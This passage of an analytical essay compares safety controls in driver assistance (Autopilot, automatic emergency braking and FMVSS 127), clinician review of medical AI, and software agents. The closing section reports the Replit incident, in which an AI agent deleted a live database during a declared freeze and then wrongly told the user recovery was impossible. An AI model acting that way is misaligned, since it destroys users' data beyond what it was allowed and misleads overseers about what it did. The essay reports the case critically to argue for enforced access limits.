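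McGee can bear most of the blame even though Tesla controls the most dependable precautions, so the jury's division of fault does not show which measure would have worked best. It is uncertain whether restricting Autosteer would have saved Benavides Leon. But without Autosteer, the car would not have kept to its lane while McGee reached for the floor, and he might have been less willing to reach down.

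### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla also defends Autopilot with published reports that purport to show far fewer crashes with the system than without it. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed that Autopilot would have saved about half a million people if it had been universally available.

Crash rates with and without Autopilot are difficult to compare because drivers use it mainly where driving is safer. If cars had one serious crash per 5 million miles on highways and one per million miles on other roads, with or without Autopilot, the overall crash rate would still be lower with Autopilot because more of those miles are on highways.

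| | Share of miles on highways | Crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| With Autopilot | 90% | 18 + 10 = 28 |
| Without Autopilot | 30% | 6 + 70 = 76 |

In this example, Autopilot has no effect on crashes, yet it appears to cut them by almost two-thirds. A fair comparison would cover the same kinds of road, weather, car and driver.

Tesla's crash data are also incomplete. According to NHTSA, the company largely receives data only for crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and it usually expresses its rates in miles per such crash. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States, so comparing Tesla's count with a national count of all those crashes would make its cars look several times safer than they are. Tesla can also miss severe crashes if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna.

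These problems do not show that Autopilot is dangerous overall, since it may prevent some crashes while contributing to others. NHTSA based its finding on the circumstances of the crashes, such as how long the hazard had been visible, rather than on a simple comparison of crash rates. Even if Autopilot reduced crashes on average, that would not justify failing to make an inexpensive safety improvement.

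Two days before the Key Largo crash, Musk argued that monitoring the driver makes sense for a system no more reliable than a person but helps little once the system is dramatically better. This could be right for a car that hardly ever needs help. McGee's car could not reliably stop at stop signs, so it needed a driver who was watching.

### Full Self-Driving and the same division of responsibility

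Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is also Level 2. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. The inquiry covers 2.9 million cars, and by December the agency was examining 62 complaints (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Many of the drivers said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla again answers that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene.

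Tesla offers automated steering on city streets as well as highways, so restricting FSD to highways would defeat much of its purpose. The car could still disable FSD in fog or glare, but only if the software detects that visibility is too poor. NHTSA began investigating that ability in October 2024 and has since upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis.

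## Automatic emergency braking as a backup to the driver

In the Uber and Tesla crashes, software drove the car and a person was supposed to watch it. With automatic emergency braking (AEB), the person drives, and the software brakes only when a collision is close and the driver has not done enough to prevent it. The Volvo system that Uber kept off in Tempe was an AEB system.

### From sensor to brakes

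Cameras, radar or both scan the road ahead. Software picks out vehicles and pedestrians, estimates how far away they are and how fast the gap is closing, and predicts whether they will be in the car's path. It then calculates the time to collision:

TTC = d / v

The time to collision is the distance d divided by the closing speed v. A pedestrian standing 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) is two seconds away. As the time runs out, the system gives an audible and visual warning. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, it applies the brakes if the driver still does not brake, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently.

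As in the Tempe car, the warning counts as an organisational measure and the automatic braking as a technical one. The added braking force is a mixed case because the driver has to brake first.

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant deceleration a needs a distance of v² / (2 × a) to stop, so it must start braking for a stationary obstacle when the time to collision (TTC) is at least v / (2 × a). With hard braking of 9 m/s², that is about 0.6 seconds before impact at 36 km/h and 1.1 seconds at 72 km/h. The software therefore has to trigger braking earlier at higher speeds, when its predictions are less certain. A pedestrian walks about 0.8 metres in 0.6 seconds and 1.6 metres in 1.1 seconds, which is enough to step into the lane or to stop at the kerb.

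Recognition is the step most likely to contain a learned component, for the same reason as in a robot's person detector. The time calculation and the brake command can be ordinary code. Manufacturers can comply with the American AEB rule, FMVSS 127, without disclosing which parts are learned. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the rule requires that a car not touch the test target, but does not specify when or how hard it must brake.

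### Crashes with and without the system

The largest body of field evidence comes from PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA run by MITRE, a not-for-profit organisation. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) linked nine carmakers' equipment data on 98 million vehicles to police reports of crashes in 16 states from 2016 to 2023. This gave 7.7 million crash-involved vehicles with both kinds of record.

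The distance each of these cars had driven is unknown, so the study compares two types of crash. AEB can stop a car from hitting the one ahead, but it should make little difference to how often another driver hits it from behind. The number of crashes of this second type therefore serves as a measure of exposure to traffic.

| | Ran into the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
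| Cars with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Cars without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.42, a reduction of 58%. Part of that reduction has other causes, such as the lower crash rate of new cars. After adjusting for model year, driver age, weather, speed limit and other factors, MITRE puts the reduction at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%. The reduction rose from 46% in cars of model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% in those of 2021 to 2023. The system was less effective in the dark, on wet roads, on bends, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle or a lorry.

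A follow-up, MITRE's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), reports up to 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes, with the largest reduction in the newest cars.

The narrow confidence interval covers only chance variation. Every car with AEB in the study also had a collision warning, so the 49% reduction is for both systems combined, not automatic braking alone. The records also do not show whether AEB was switched on, so the reduction may be larger when it is. However, if sudden automatic braking caused other drivers to hit these cars from behind 5% more often, the exposure measure would be too high and the true reduction would be 46%.

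MITRE's estimate for pedestrian AEB is much lower, a 9% reduction (interval 3% to 14%) in injury crashes where the front of a single car struck a pedestrian or another person outside a vehicle. The reduction is 26% in the unadjusted counts, so the estimate depends heavily on the adjustments.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, found a larger effect. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared cars with and without the system among models that offered it as an option. It used crash rates per insured vehicle year and a comparison with a type of crash that the system could not affect. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (IIHS, 2022) reports that cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries.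 IIHS's estimate may be larger because buyers who pay for a safety option drive more carefully, or because MITRE's broader category includes people whom the systems detect less well, such as cyclists. Both studies found a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

At night on roads without streetlights, IIHS found no difference between cars with and without the system. IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) adds that more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in those conditions. If a third of pedestrian deaths happened on unlit roads at night, a system that prevented none of those deaths and 30% of the rest would prevent 20% overall. MITRE found no effect of lighting on pedestrian AEB, but acknowledges that it may have had too few crashes to detect one.

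### An added safeguard and a sole safeguard

An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system that misses half of the hazards it should brake for can still be a good safeguard, depending on who else is protecting the people on the road. Suppose that a car has to brake a million times to avoid a collision, that the driver fails to brake 100 of those times, and that AEB misses half of the hazards.

| Protection | Calculation | Collisions |
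|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 1,000,000 × 0.0001 | 100 |
| Driver with AEB as a backup | 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 | 50 |
| AEB only | 1,000,000 × 0.5 | 500,000 |

This system halves the number of collisions when it backs up a driver, but if it replaced the driver, there would be 5,000 times as many collisions as with the driver alone. To match the driver, it would have to miss no more than 1 hazard in 10,000. Showing this statistically would take about 30,000 independent demands without a miss, by the same calculation as for cameras that stop robots.

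The 0.5 has to be AEB's miss rate for hazards the driver has already missed. A system could detect 95% of all hazards and still miss half of these, because darkness, glare and heavy rain hinder cameras as well as people. Suppose 40 of the driver's 100 failures happen on unlit roads, where AEB misses everything, and 60 happen in good light, where it misses 30%. That leaves 40 + 18 = 58 collisions. Even if AEB worked perfectly in good light, 40 collisions would remain, so engineers could prevent more collisions by making it work in the dark.

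### Whether drivers take more risks

The calculation assumes that drivers are as careful with AEB as without it. Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risks when they feel better protected, for example by following the car ahead more closely or glancing at a phone more often. In this calculation, the benefit would disappear if drivers failed 200 times instead of 100.

Crash studies measure the combined effect of the braking system and any change in driver behaviour. A 49% reduction could come from a system that prevents 49% of collisions among drivers who have not changed, or from one that prevents 60% among drivers who have about 27% more lapses. The PARTS data therefore cannot show whether drivers take more risks, but any extra risk has not cancelled the benefit in rear-end crashes. The benefit for pedestrians is smaller, and if the true net reduction is 9%, a further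 10% rise in lapses would cancel it.

The IIHS result for unlit roads is weak, indirect evidence that pedestrian AEB has not made drivers much less careful in general. If it had, and the system does nothing on unlit roads, drivers with it should have hit more pedestrians there than other drivers did. They did not, although a small benefit from the system in the dark could have hidden a small increase in carelessness.

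AEB may also cause less complacency than Autopilot. It does not steer or keep a distance, so inattentive drivers still get an early scare, which Uber's operator did not. It also intervenes so rarely that most drivers have little chance to get used to relying on it. Complacency may be greater in cars that combine AEB with automated steering. George McGee, the driver in the Key Largo crash, believed that his Tesla would stop for a parked vehicle. Measuring the effect directly would require recording the same drivers' speed, following distance and glances before and after they got AEB.

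### Braking for nothing

When a robot arm stops for a coat on a hook, some production is lost, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway for a shadow can cause a crash. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision only if its gap in seconds is at least as long as its driver's reaction time. At 100 km/h, a driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react would need another 14 metres to avoid a collision.

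False activations have to be extremely rare relative to the number of harmless objects a car passes, because that number is so large. If a car passes 1,000 of them per kilometre and the software mistakes one in ten million for an imminent collision, the car brakes unnecessarily every 10,000 kilometres, or about once a year for many drivers. A backup can reduce false activations by staying inactive in doubtful cases, since the driver will deal with most of them, but a system that is the only safeguard has to act in those cases too.

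In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into false braking by certain Freightliner lorries. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports 18 complaints of lorries braking with no obstacle present, in some cases to a complete stop in their lane. The number of complaints does not give the rate of false braking, because it depends on how many affected drivers complained and how far the lorries had travelled. In consultations on a possible AEB rule for heavy lorries, other drivers described braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a bend.

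Drivers who experience false activations will want to turn the system off. FMVSS 127 prohibits manufacturers from fitting a control whose sole purpose is to do so. This prohibition is consistent with Dyreborg and colleagues' finding that technical measures work best when people cannot choose whether to use them, but it makes false activations harder to avoid.

### What FMVSS 127 requires

NHTSA adopted the rule in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks, with a deadline of September 2029 for most manufacturers. It has four main requirements:

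- The car must warn the driver and brake automatically when a collision is imminent. This applies between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian.
- In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the vehicle or pedestrian dummy at all.
- The car must pass two tests for false activation.
- The car must detect malfunctions, including blocked sensors, and tell the driver about them.

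According to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, argued that NHTSA had not shown that the whole fleet could meet the no-contact requirement. In NHTSA's tests of 2023 models, only one car avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, and it did not do so on every run of the hardest test.

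NHTSA answered that it has the authority to set standards that force manufacturers to improve their technology, even if no existing car meets every requirement yet. The best-performing car cost less than the average new car and had not been designed for the rule. In IIHS tests at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target on every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 models.

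Manufacturers also asked NHTSA to allow several attempts at each test, with five passes out of seven being enough, for example, but NHTSA refused. The five-out-of-seven rule would have been lenient, because a car that hits the dummy on one run in five would still pass about 85% of the time. But a ban on any contact is demanding for a system whose performance varies, because a car that avoids contact on 99% of runs has only a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without contact.

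Toyota and Volkswagen wanted to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, partly because they expected the stricter test to cause more false braking. At high speeds, a system has to act before it is clear what a pedestrian or another driver will do. The Alliance added a simulation of a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstacle. The car had to respond within 0.35 seconds, faster than a driver behind it could react.

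NHTSA calculated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 moderate ones, three serious ones and one death each year. It valued this loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the benefits of pedestrian AEB. It called the fears about false braking speculative because the companies had no data showing an increase. NHTSA also had no data, and assumed that the rate would stay the same. It argued that a change in the rate was unlikely to matter because the rule's benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs.

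That ratio is the right one for deciding whether to have a rule at all. The choice between requiring no contact and allowing low-speed contact depends on a much smaller sum, the $179.1 million plus a benefit in collisions between vehicles that NHTSA could not estimate precisely. The more lenient version would be safer if the stricter test caused false braking that did more harm than this, but neither side has measured that harm.

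NHTSA also argued that defect investigations and recalls deal with false braking better than a fixed test would, because the circumstances vary so much. They do vary, but investigations can be slow. The Freightliner investigation was still open in November 2026, three and a half years after it began.

### The proposed delay

In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The new administration wanted to re-examine the rule first, and the court suspended the case in February.

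On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the main deadline to September 2031. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the proposal. The public has 60 days to comment after it appears in the Federal Register. The agency is asking for data on feasibility and on false braking, a question it had set aside two years earlier.

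NHTSA's stated reason is that the technology has progressed less than expected. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. This supports the industry's view of the 2029 deadline. But a rule meant to force progress works only if manufacturers expect to be held to it, and they have had reason to doubt that since early 2025.

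Land Line reports that the agency also fears manufacturers would be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some cars. That is a better argument for delay than the systems' imperfections, because almost all new cars already have AEB and, according to field data, it prevents many crashes. A staged deadline, starting with the daylight and lower-speed tests, would bring some of the benefit sooner.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) opposes the delay. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the group finds it confusing that the same department is speeding up the approval of autonomous vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking. The group has a point, because a car without a driver has nobody to catch the hazards that its braking system misses.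 The comparison is inexact, though, since autonomous vehicles often carry more sensors than ordinary cars.

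## Clinicians who check the output of medical AI

With much medical AI, a person is supposed to correct the software's mistakes. A program marks a suspicious area on a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) or suggests a diagnosis, and a clinician decides whether to accept the result. Manufacturers record a device's hazards and the measures against them in a risk management file. If they list the clinician's review there as a risk control, patients' safety depends partly on how often clinicians notice that the software is wrong.

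### The order of risk controls for medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, gives manufacturers three options in order of priority. The European Committee for Standardization's edition, *Medical devices* (2012), lists them as inherent safety by design, protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and information for safety. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, makes much the same order a legal requirement. The examples below, for a program that reads mammograms, are hypothetical.

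| Step in the Regulation | Example | What the radiologist must do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design and manufacture | Train the program on images from every scanner it will work with | Nothing, for the errors this prevents |
| Protection measures | Withhold the suggestion when the image is blurred | Read the image unaided |
| Protection measures, including alarms | Show a warning beside a doubtful suggestion | Notice the warning and question the suggestion |
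| Information for safety and training | Tell radiologists to check every suggestion | Notice the error without help |

The clinician's review belongs to the last step because a manufacturer can ask for it but cannot carry it out. Alarms are in the second step, like the emergency stop in ISO 12100, although both work only if somebody acts.

The Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. For example, a program that withheld most of its suggestions would help few patients, even though it would make few errors.

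### Whether information can count as reducing a risk

Suppose the mammography program is wrong about 5 patients in 100. If the manufacturer assumes that radiologists who follow the handbook catch 90% of these errors, the file shows 0.5 errors per 100 patients. If the manufacturer does not count the instruction as reducing errors, the file shows 5 per 100.

In November 2010 the European Commission formally objected to several standards, including the European edition of ISO 14971. The standards were then assessed in detail against the requirements of the EU's medical device directives. CEN's 2012 edition kept the text of the standard but added annexes that listed seven "content deviations" from the directives then in force. The main directive required manufacturers to tell users about residual risks, and under the seventh deviation this was taken to imply that telling them does not reduce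 those risks any further. Manufacturers were therefore not to attribute "any additional risk reduction" to information given to users. Under the fifth deviation, they also had to apply all three risk control options, even if the first had already made the risk acceptable, unless the others would not improve safety.

Notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess devices for the European market, disputed the seventh deviation together with industry associations. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) follows ISO's guidance (2013) in distinguishing information for safety, which asks the user to do or avoid something, from disclosure of residual risk. "Do not use this program on patients with breast implants" is information for safety, while "This program misses 1 cancer in 20" only discloses a residual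 risk. The group argued that manufacturers may count information for safety as a risk control, but not disclosure of residual risk.

The group's members included employees of Philips, Siemens Healthcare and other manufacturers, and the Commission had not accepted the paper. The paper's reading of the directive is still the better one, because a duty to disclose the remaining risk does not imply that instructions have no effect. The stricter reading does have the practical advantage of stopping a manufacturer from removing a risk from the file by adding a sentence to the handbook. The paper partly addresses this problem by having assessors ask whether the manufacturer has shown that its information for safety is effective.

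ISO revised the standard in 2019. According to BSI, the European version at first had no annexes linking it to European law, and a December 2021 amendment added them for the Medical Device Regulation and the parallel regulation on diagnostic tests. BSI says the standard now matches the law more closely than it did in 2012. The wording of the Medical Device Regulation supports the notified bodies' position, because it lists information for safety among the measures for reducing risks and puts the duty to disclose residual risks in a separate sentence.

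A manufacturer can therefore probably claim some credit for a clinician's review today, after doing what is possible in the first two steps. The Regulation does not specify how much. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, but their awareness does not show how many errors they catch. Measuring that requires experiments in which the software makes errors that the researchers know about.

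### Radiologists with a simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps determine what happens to the patient next. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed that the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

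| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years' experience on average and still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. By comparison, the usual assumption is that a trained plant operator fails 1 time in 10.

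The comparison is harsh on the radiologists. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment does not show how many of these errors they would have made on their own. A wrong category also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, adds that the figures cannot be applied directly to practice because the system was simulated. But real programs would not necessarily produce better results. In the experiment, ten correct suggestions were enough to establish trust. A radiologist in a screening clinic may see hundreds in a row, which is similar to the conditions in which Uber's operator became least watchful.

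Experience made more difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain with and without AI marks, some of which falsely indicated aneurysms. For the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. With so few readers, one or two cautious individuals could account for the difference.

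### Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

Large language models, which generate text in answer to questions, can offer a diagnosis and give fluent reasons for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

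Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with the errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who relied on it was probably larger.

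All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. This was far more training than a hospital is likely to give each user of a program, yet the physicians' review was still not dependable. The trial had no untrained group, so its results do not show whether the training helped.

Warnings about particular cases seem to work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, again with serious errors in three. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic-light signal based on assessments by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

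The traffic light is still an organisational measure, since the physician has to heed it. The trial may also overstate how well the light detects errors, because the researchers planted the errors themselves and there was no particular reason for the other three models to make them too. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same one, and the light would then be green.

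Explanations have been less useful. In an earlier experiment described in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing what had influenced the software did not remove the effect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the researchers concluded clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI.

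### When AI with human review does better

AI can still help clinicians. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After recording each answer, they saw the answer given by CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. The study had no separate control group, but each physician's first answers serve as a comparison.

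The published counts allow the results to be separated by whether CORA was right.

| | Decisions | Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 | 577 |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 | 31 |
| Total | 736 | 521 | 608 |

The physicians gained 104 correct answers where CORA was right and lost 17 where it was wrong, a clear overall benefit. But their review failed as a control on CORA's errors in 61 of 92 cases (66%). At that failure rate, the 5 errors per 100 patients in the mammography example would fall to 3.3, not to the 0.5 in the file.

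CORA's citations were intended to help people check the software, but they seem to have made some of its errors more convincing. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support in the cited sources kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought a source supported CORA. The physicians judged for themselves whether the sources supported CORA, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

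The table also shows that review can add more errors than it removes. CORA alone was right in 644 decisions, while the physicians who reviewed it were right in 608. They corrected 31 of its errors but rejected or abandoned 67 of its correct answers. Everett's collaborative workflow was also not clearly better than AI alone, and a 2025 review of 52 studies, quoted in Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform medical AI alone. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

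Dropping the review on this basis would be rash, because these studies used written cases or exam questions with the relevant facts already selected. Chanda and colleagues also tested several models on open-ended questions from case reports published after the models' training. Llama 4, the model family that supplied CORA's answers in the physician study, answered 62% of these correctly with CORA's search. The change of format explains some of the drop, but performance on familiar exam questions poorly predicts performance on unfamiliar patients.

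Physicians may also defer to AI less in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real consultations, in which a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a comparison of all the notes cannot show what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

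### Technical alternatives to relying on review

**Withholding unreliable output.** A program can show its suggestion only when it is likely to be right. This measure does not rely on clinicians to resist bad advice, because they never see the suggestions that are withheld. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested it on 259 clinicians in nine American states. The cases came from real patients with acute respiratory failure, who may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or several of these.

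Each clinician treated three patients on paper without AI and six with it. On decisions where the AI was liable to mislead, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its wrong predictions. Accuracy partly recovered when the software instead withheld its prediction and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. But clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they did without AI, especially clinicians who had never used AI in their practice. Although they had ticked a box to confirm that a withheld prediction could mean anything, some perhaps took it as a sign that nothing was wrong. In respiratory failure, leaving a condition untreated may be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary treatment.

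The software in this test also had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real program has to estimate its own reliability, and language models do this badly. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test on psychiatric cases, most models gave a diagnosis in more than 60% of the cases where experts thought the information insufficient, even though they were allowed to abstain. One model that abstained more readily also abstained in nearly 60% of the cases with sufficient information. Developers face the same trade-off when they set the threshold of a camera that stops a robot.

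**Recording the clinician's reading first.** The software can hide its suggestion until the clinician has saved an answer, as in Chanda's study. This guarantees one judgment that the AI has not influenced, which brings the two layers closer to the independence that layer-of-protection analysis assumes. The AI can still influence the final decision. After recording their answers, the physicians in that study changed 17 correct ones to CORA's wrong ones. Every physician worked in this order, so the study cannot show whether the order helped. Everett and colleagues found gains both with the AI first and with the AI second, so the usefulness of AI does not seem to depend on the order.

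Recording a first reading also does not ensure a careful second look. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not the BI-RADS category, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

A hospital could use the record to send every disagreement to a second clinician who has seen neither answer. In Chanda's study, either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right in 219 of 736 decisions, so at least those 219 (about 30%) would have needed a second opinion. That may be too many for a busy department, though the share would be lower where most cases are easy. The hospital can also count from the record how often its clinicians abandon correct readings, which is evidence it needs to support a claim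 for clinician review.

**Blocking use outside the validated population.** If a manufacturer has tested a program only on women over 40 and on two makes of scanner, the software could read the age and scanner from the image file and refuse images from outside the tested group. This is like restricting Autosteer to the roads it was designed for. Suppose that 10 of every 100 images come from outside the tested group, and that the program is wrong about 20% of those and 4% of the others. The block would reduce the program's errors from 5.6 to 3.6 per 100 images, and clinicians would read the 10 blocked images unaided.

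There seems to be little published evidence on how such blocks affect patients. The blocks are easier to verify than the program's confidence, because an engineer can submit an image from the wrong scanner and see whether the software rejects it. They cannot help with a patient who meets every listed criterion but has an unusual form of the disease. Jabbour's result also suggests that hospitals should check how clinicians treat patients for whom the software gives no output.

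### Whether the ranking suits hospitals

A broader objection is that the hierarchy comes from industries with little resemblance to a hospital ward. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, looked at 42 risk controls that clinical teams in four British hospitals planned between 2014 and 2016. The teams had been trained to find hazards before anybody was harmed. Two worked on medication safety, one on sepsis and one on blood clots in the veins.

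By NIOSH's ranking, 35 of the 42 controls were administrative, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution, which replaced several types of pump with a single standard one. None was an elimination. Administrative controls made up a much larger share than they did among the Danish construction coordinators whom Ajslev and colleagues observed.

Liberati and colleagues doubt that the teams simply chose badly. They argue that the hierarchy classes all "training" as one weak measure, although it can mean anything from a lecture to a realistic simulation with the whole team. The hierarchy also doesn't account for how well a measure fits its hazard, and so ranks equipment above teaching even where the problem is that staff don't know a procedure. It also leaves out the support from managers and respected colleagues that determines whether a measure lasts. They would prefer to classify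 safety strategies without ranking them.

The same count supports a less flattering explanation, that teams choose weak measures because they are cheap and within their power. A ward team can reorganise its notes or appoint a "champion" next week, but it cannot redesign an infusion pump. Liberati and colleagues acknowledge that the hierarchy assumes stronger controls are harder to design and implement, and that hospitals may be poor at devising controls. Their study does not show which explanation is right, because it classified planned measures and did not measure whether they reduced harm to patients. The National Health Service in England still uses the ranking. *Fall prevention through a systems approach* describes a recent national course for patient safety specialists, completed by 483 people, that encouraged them to use it.

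The point about fit is persuasive, and Dyreborg and colleagues' review of workplace injuries includes exceptions to the ranking that are consistent with it. But it weakens the case for having clinicians review the output of medical AI. Review works well for errors a clinician can see, such as a cited source that plainly does not support the answer, but poorly for plausible errors, which will be most of the errors left in a program that is usually right.

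One of the six engineering controls in Liberati's sample has the same limitation. It was prescribing software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. The software guarantees that a check takes place, which a written rule would not, but how many wrong prescriptions it stops still depends on the pharmacist.

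## Software agents governed by instructions or by access limits

A software agent acts on its own output, unlike a program that reads mammograms, which only makes a suggestion that a radiologist can reject. The agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files and change databases, often in long sequences that nobody checks step by step. Its users can instruct it not to do certain things, or they can limit what it can do. In July 2025, a user of an agent made by the software company Replit relied on instructions.

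### The deleted database

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's agent by describing an app in plain language and letting the agent write the code. On the ninth day, according to Tom's Hardware, he discovered that the agent had deleted the live database. SaaStr says it held 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters.

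The freeze existed only as text in a conversation. According to Lemkin, Replit's system had no way to enforce it. The app he was still building and the live version also shared a database, which he had not expected, so any command that damaged the test data also damaged the real data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data while working in development, and wrote that this "should never be possible" (Fortune (2025)). Most of the other details come from Lemkin. The Stack points out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, and that "production" is a grand term for a quickly built test project. This leaves fair doubts about the size of the loss and why the agent ran the command, but the agent clearly had the access it needed to run it.

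When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked after some database queries came back empty. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Replit's introductory guide described a rollback that covered database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The rollback did not depend on the agent, but somebody had to try it, and according to SaaStr the agent's false answer nearly prevented the recovery.

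### What Replit changed

| Change | Effect | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and live databases | The agent cannot modify the live one | Permissions that are set correctly |
| Better saved versions of the whole project | The user can restore code and data with one click | Somebody noticing the loss |
| Planning mode | The agent drafts a list of tasks before touching code or data | The user choosing this mode |
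| Documentation made available to the agent | Better answers about recovery | The model using the documentation correctly |

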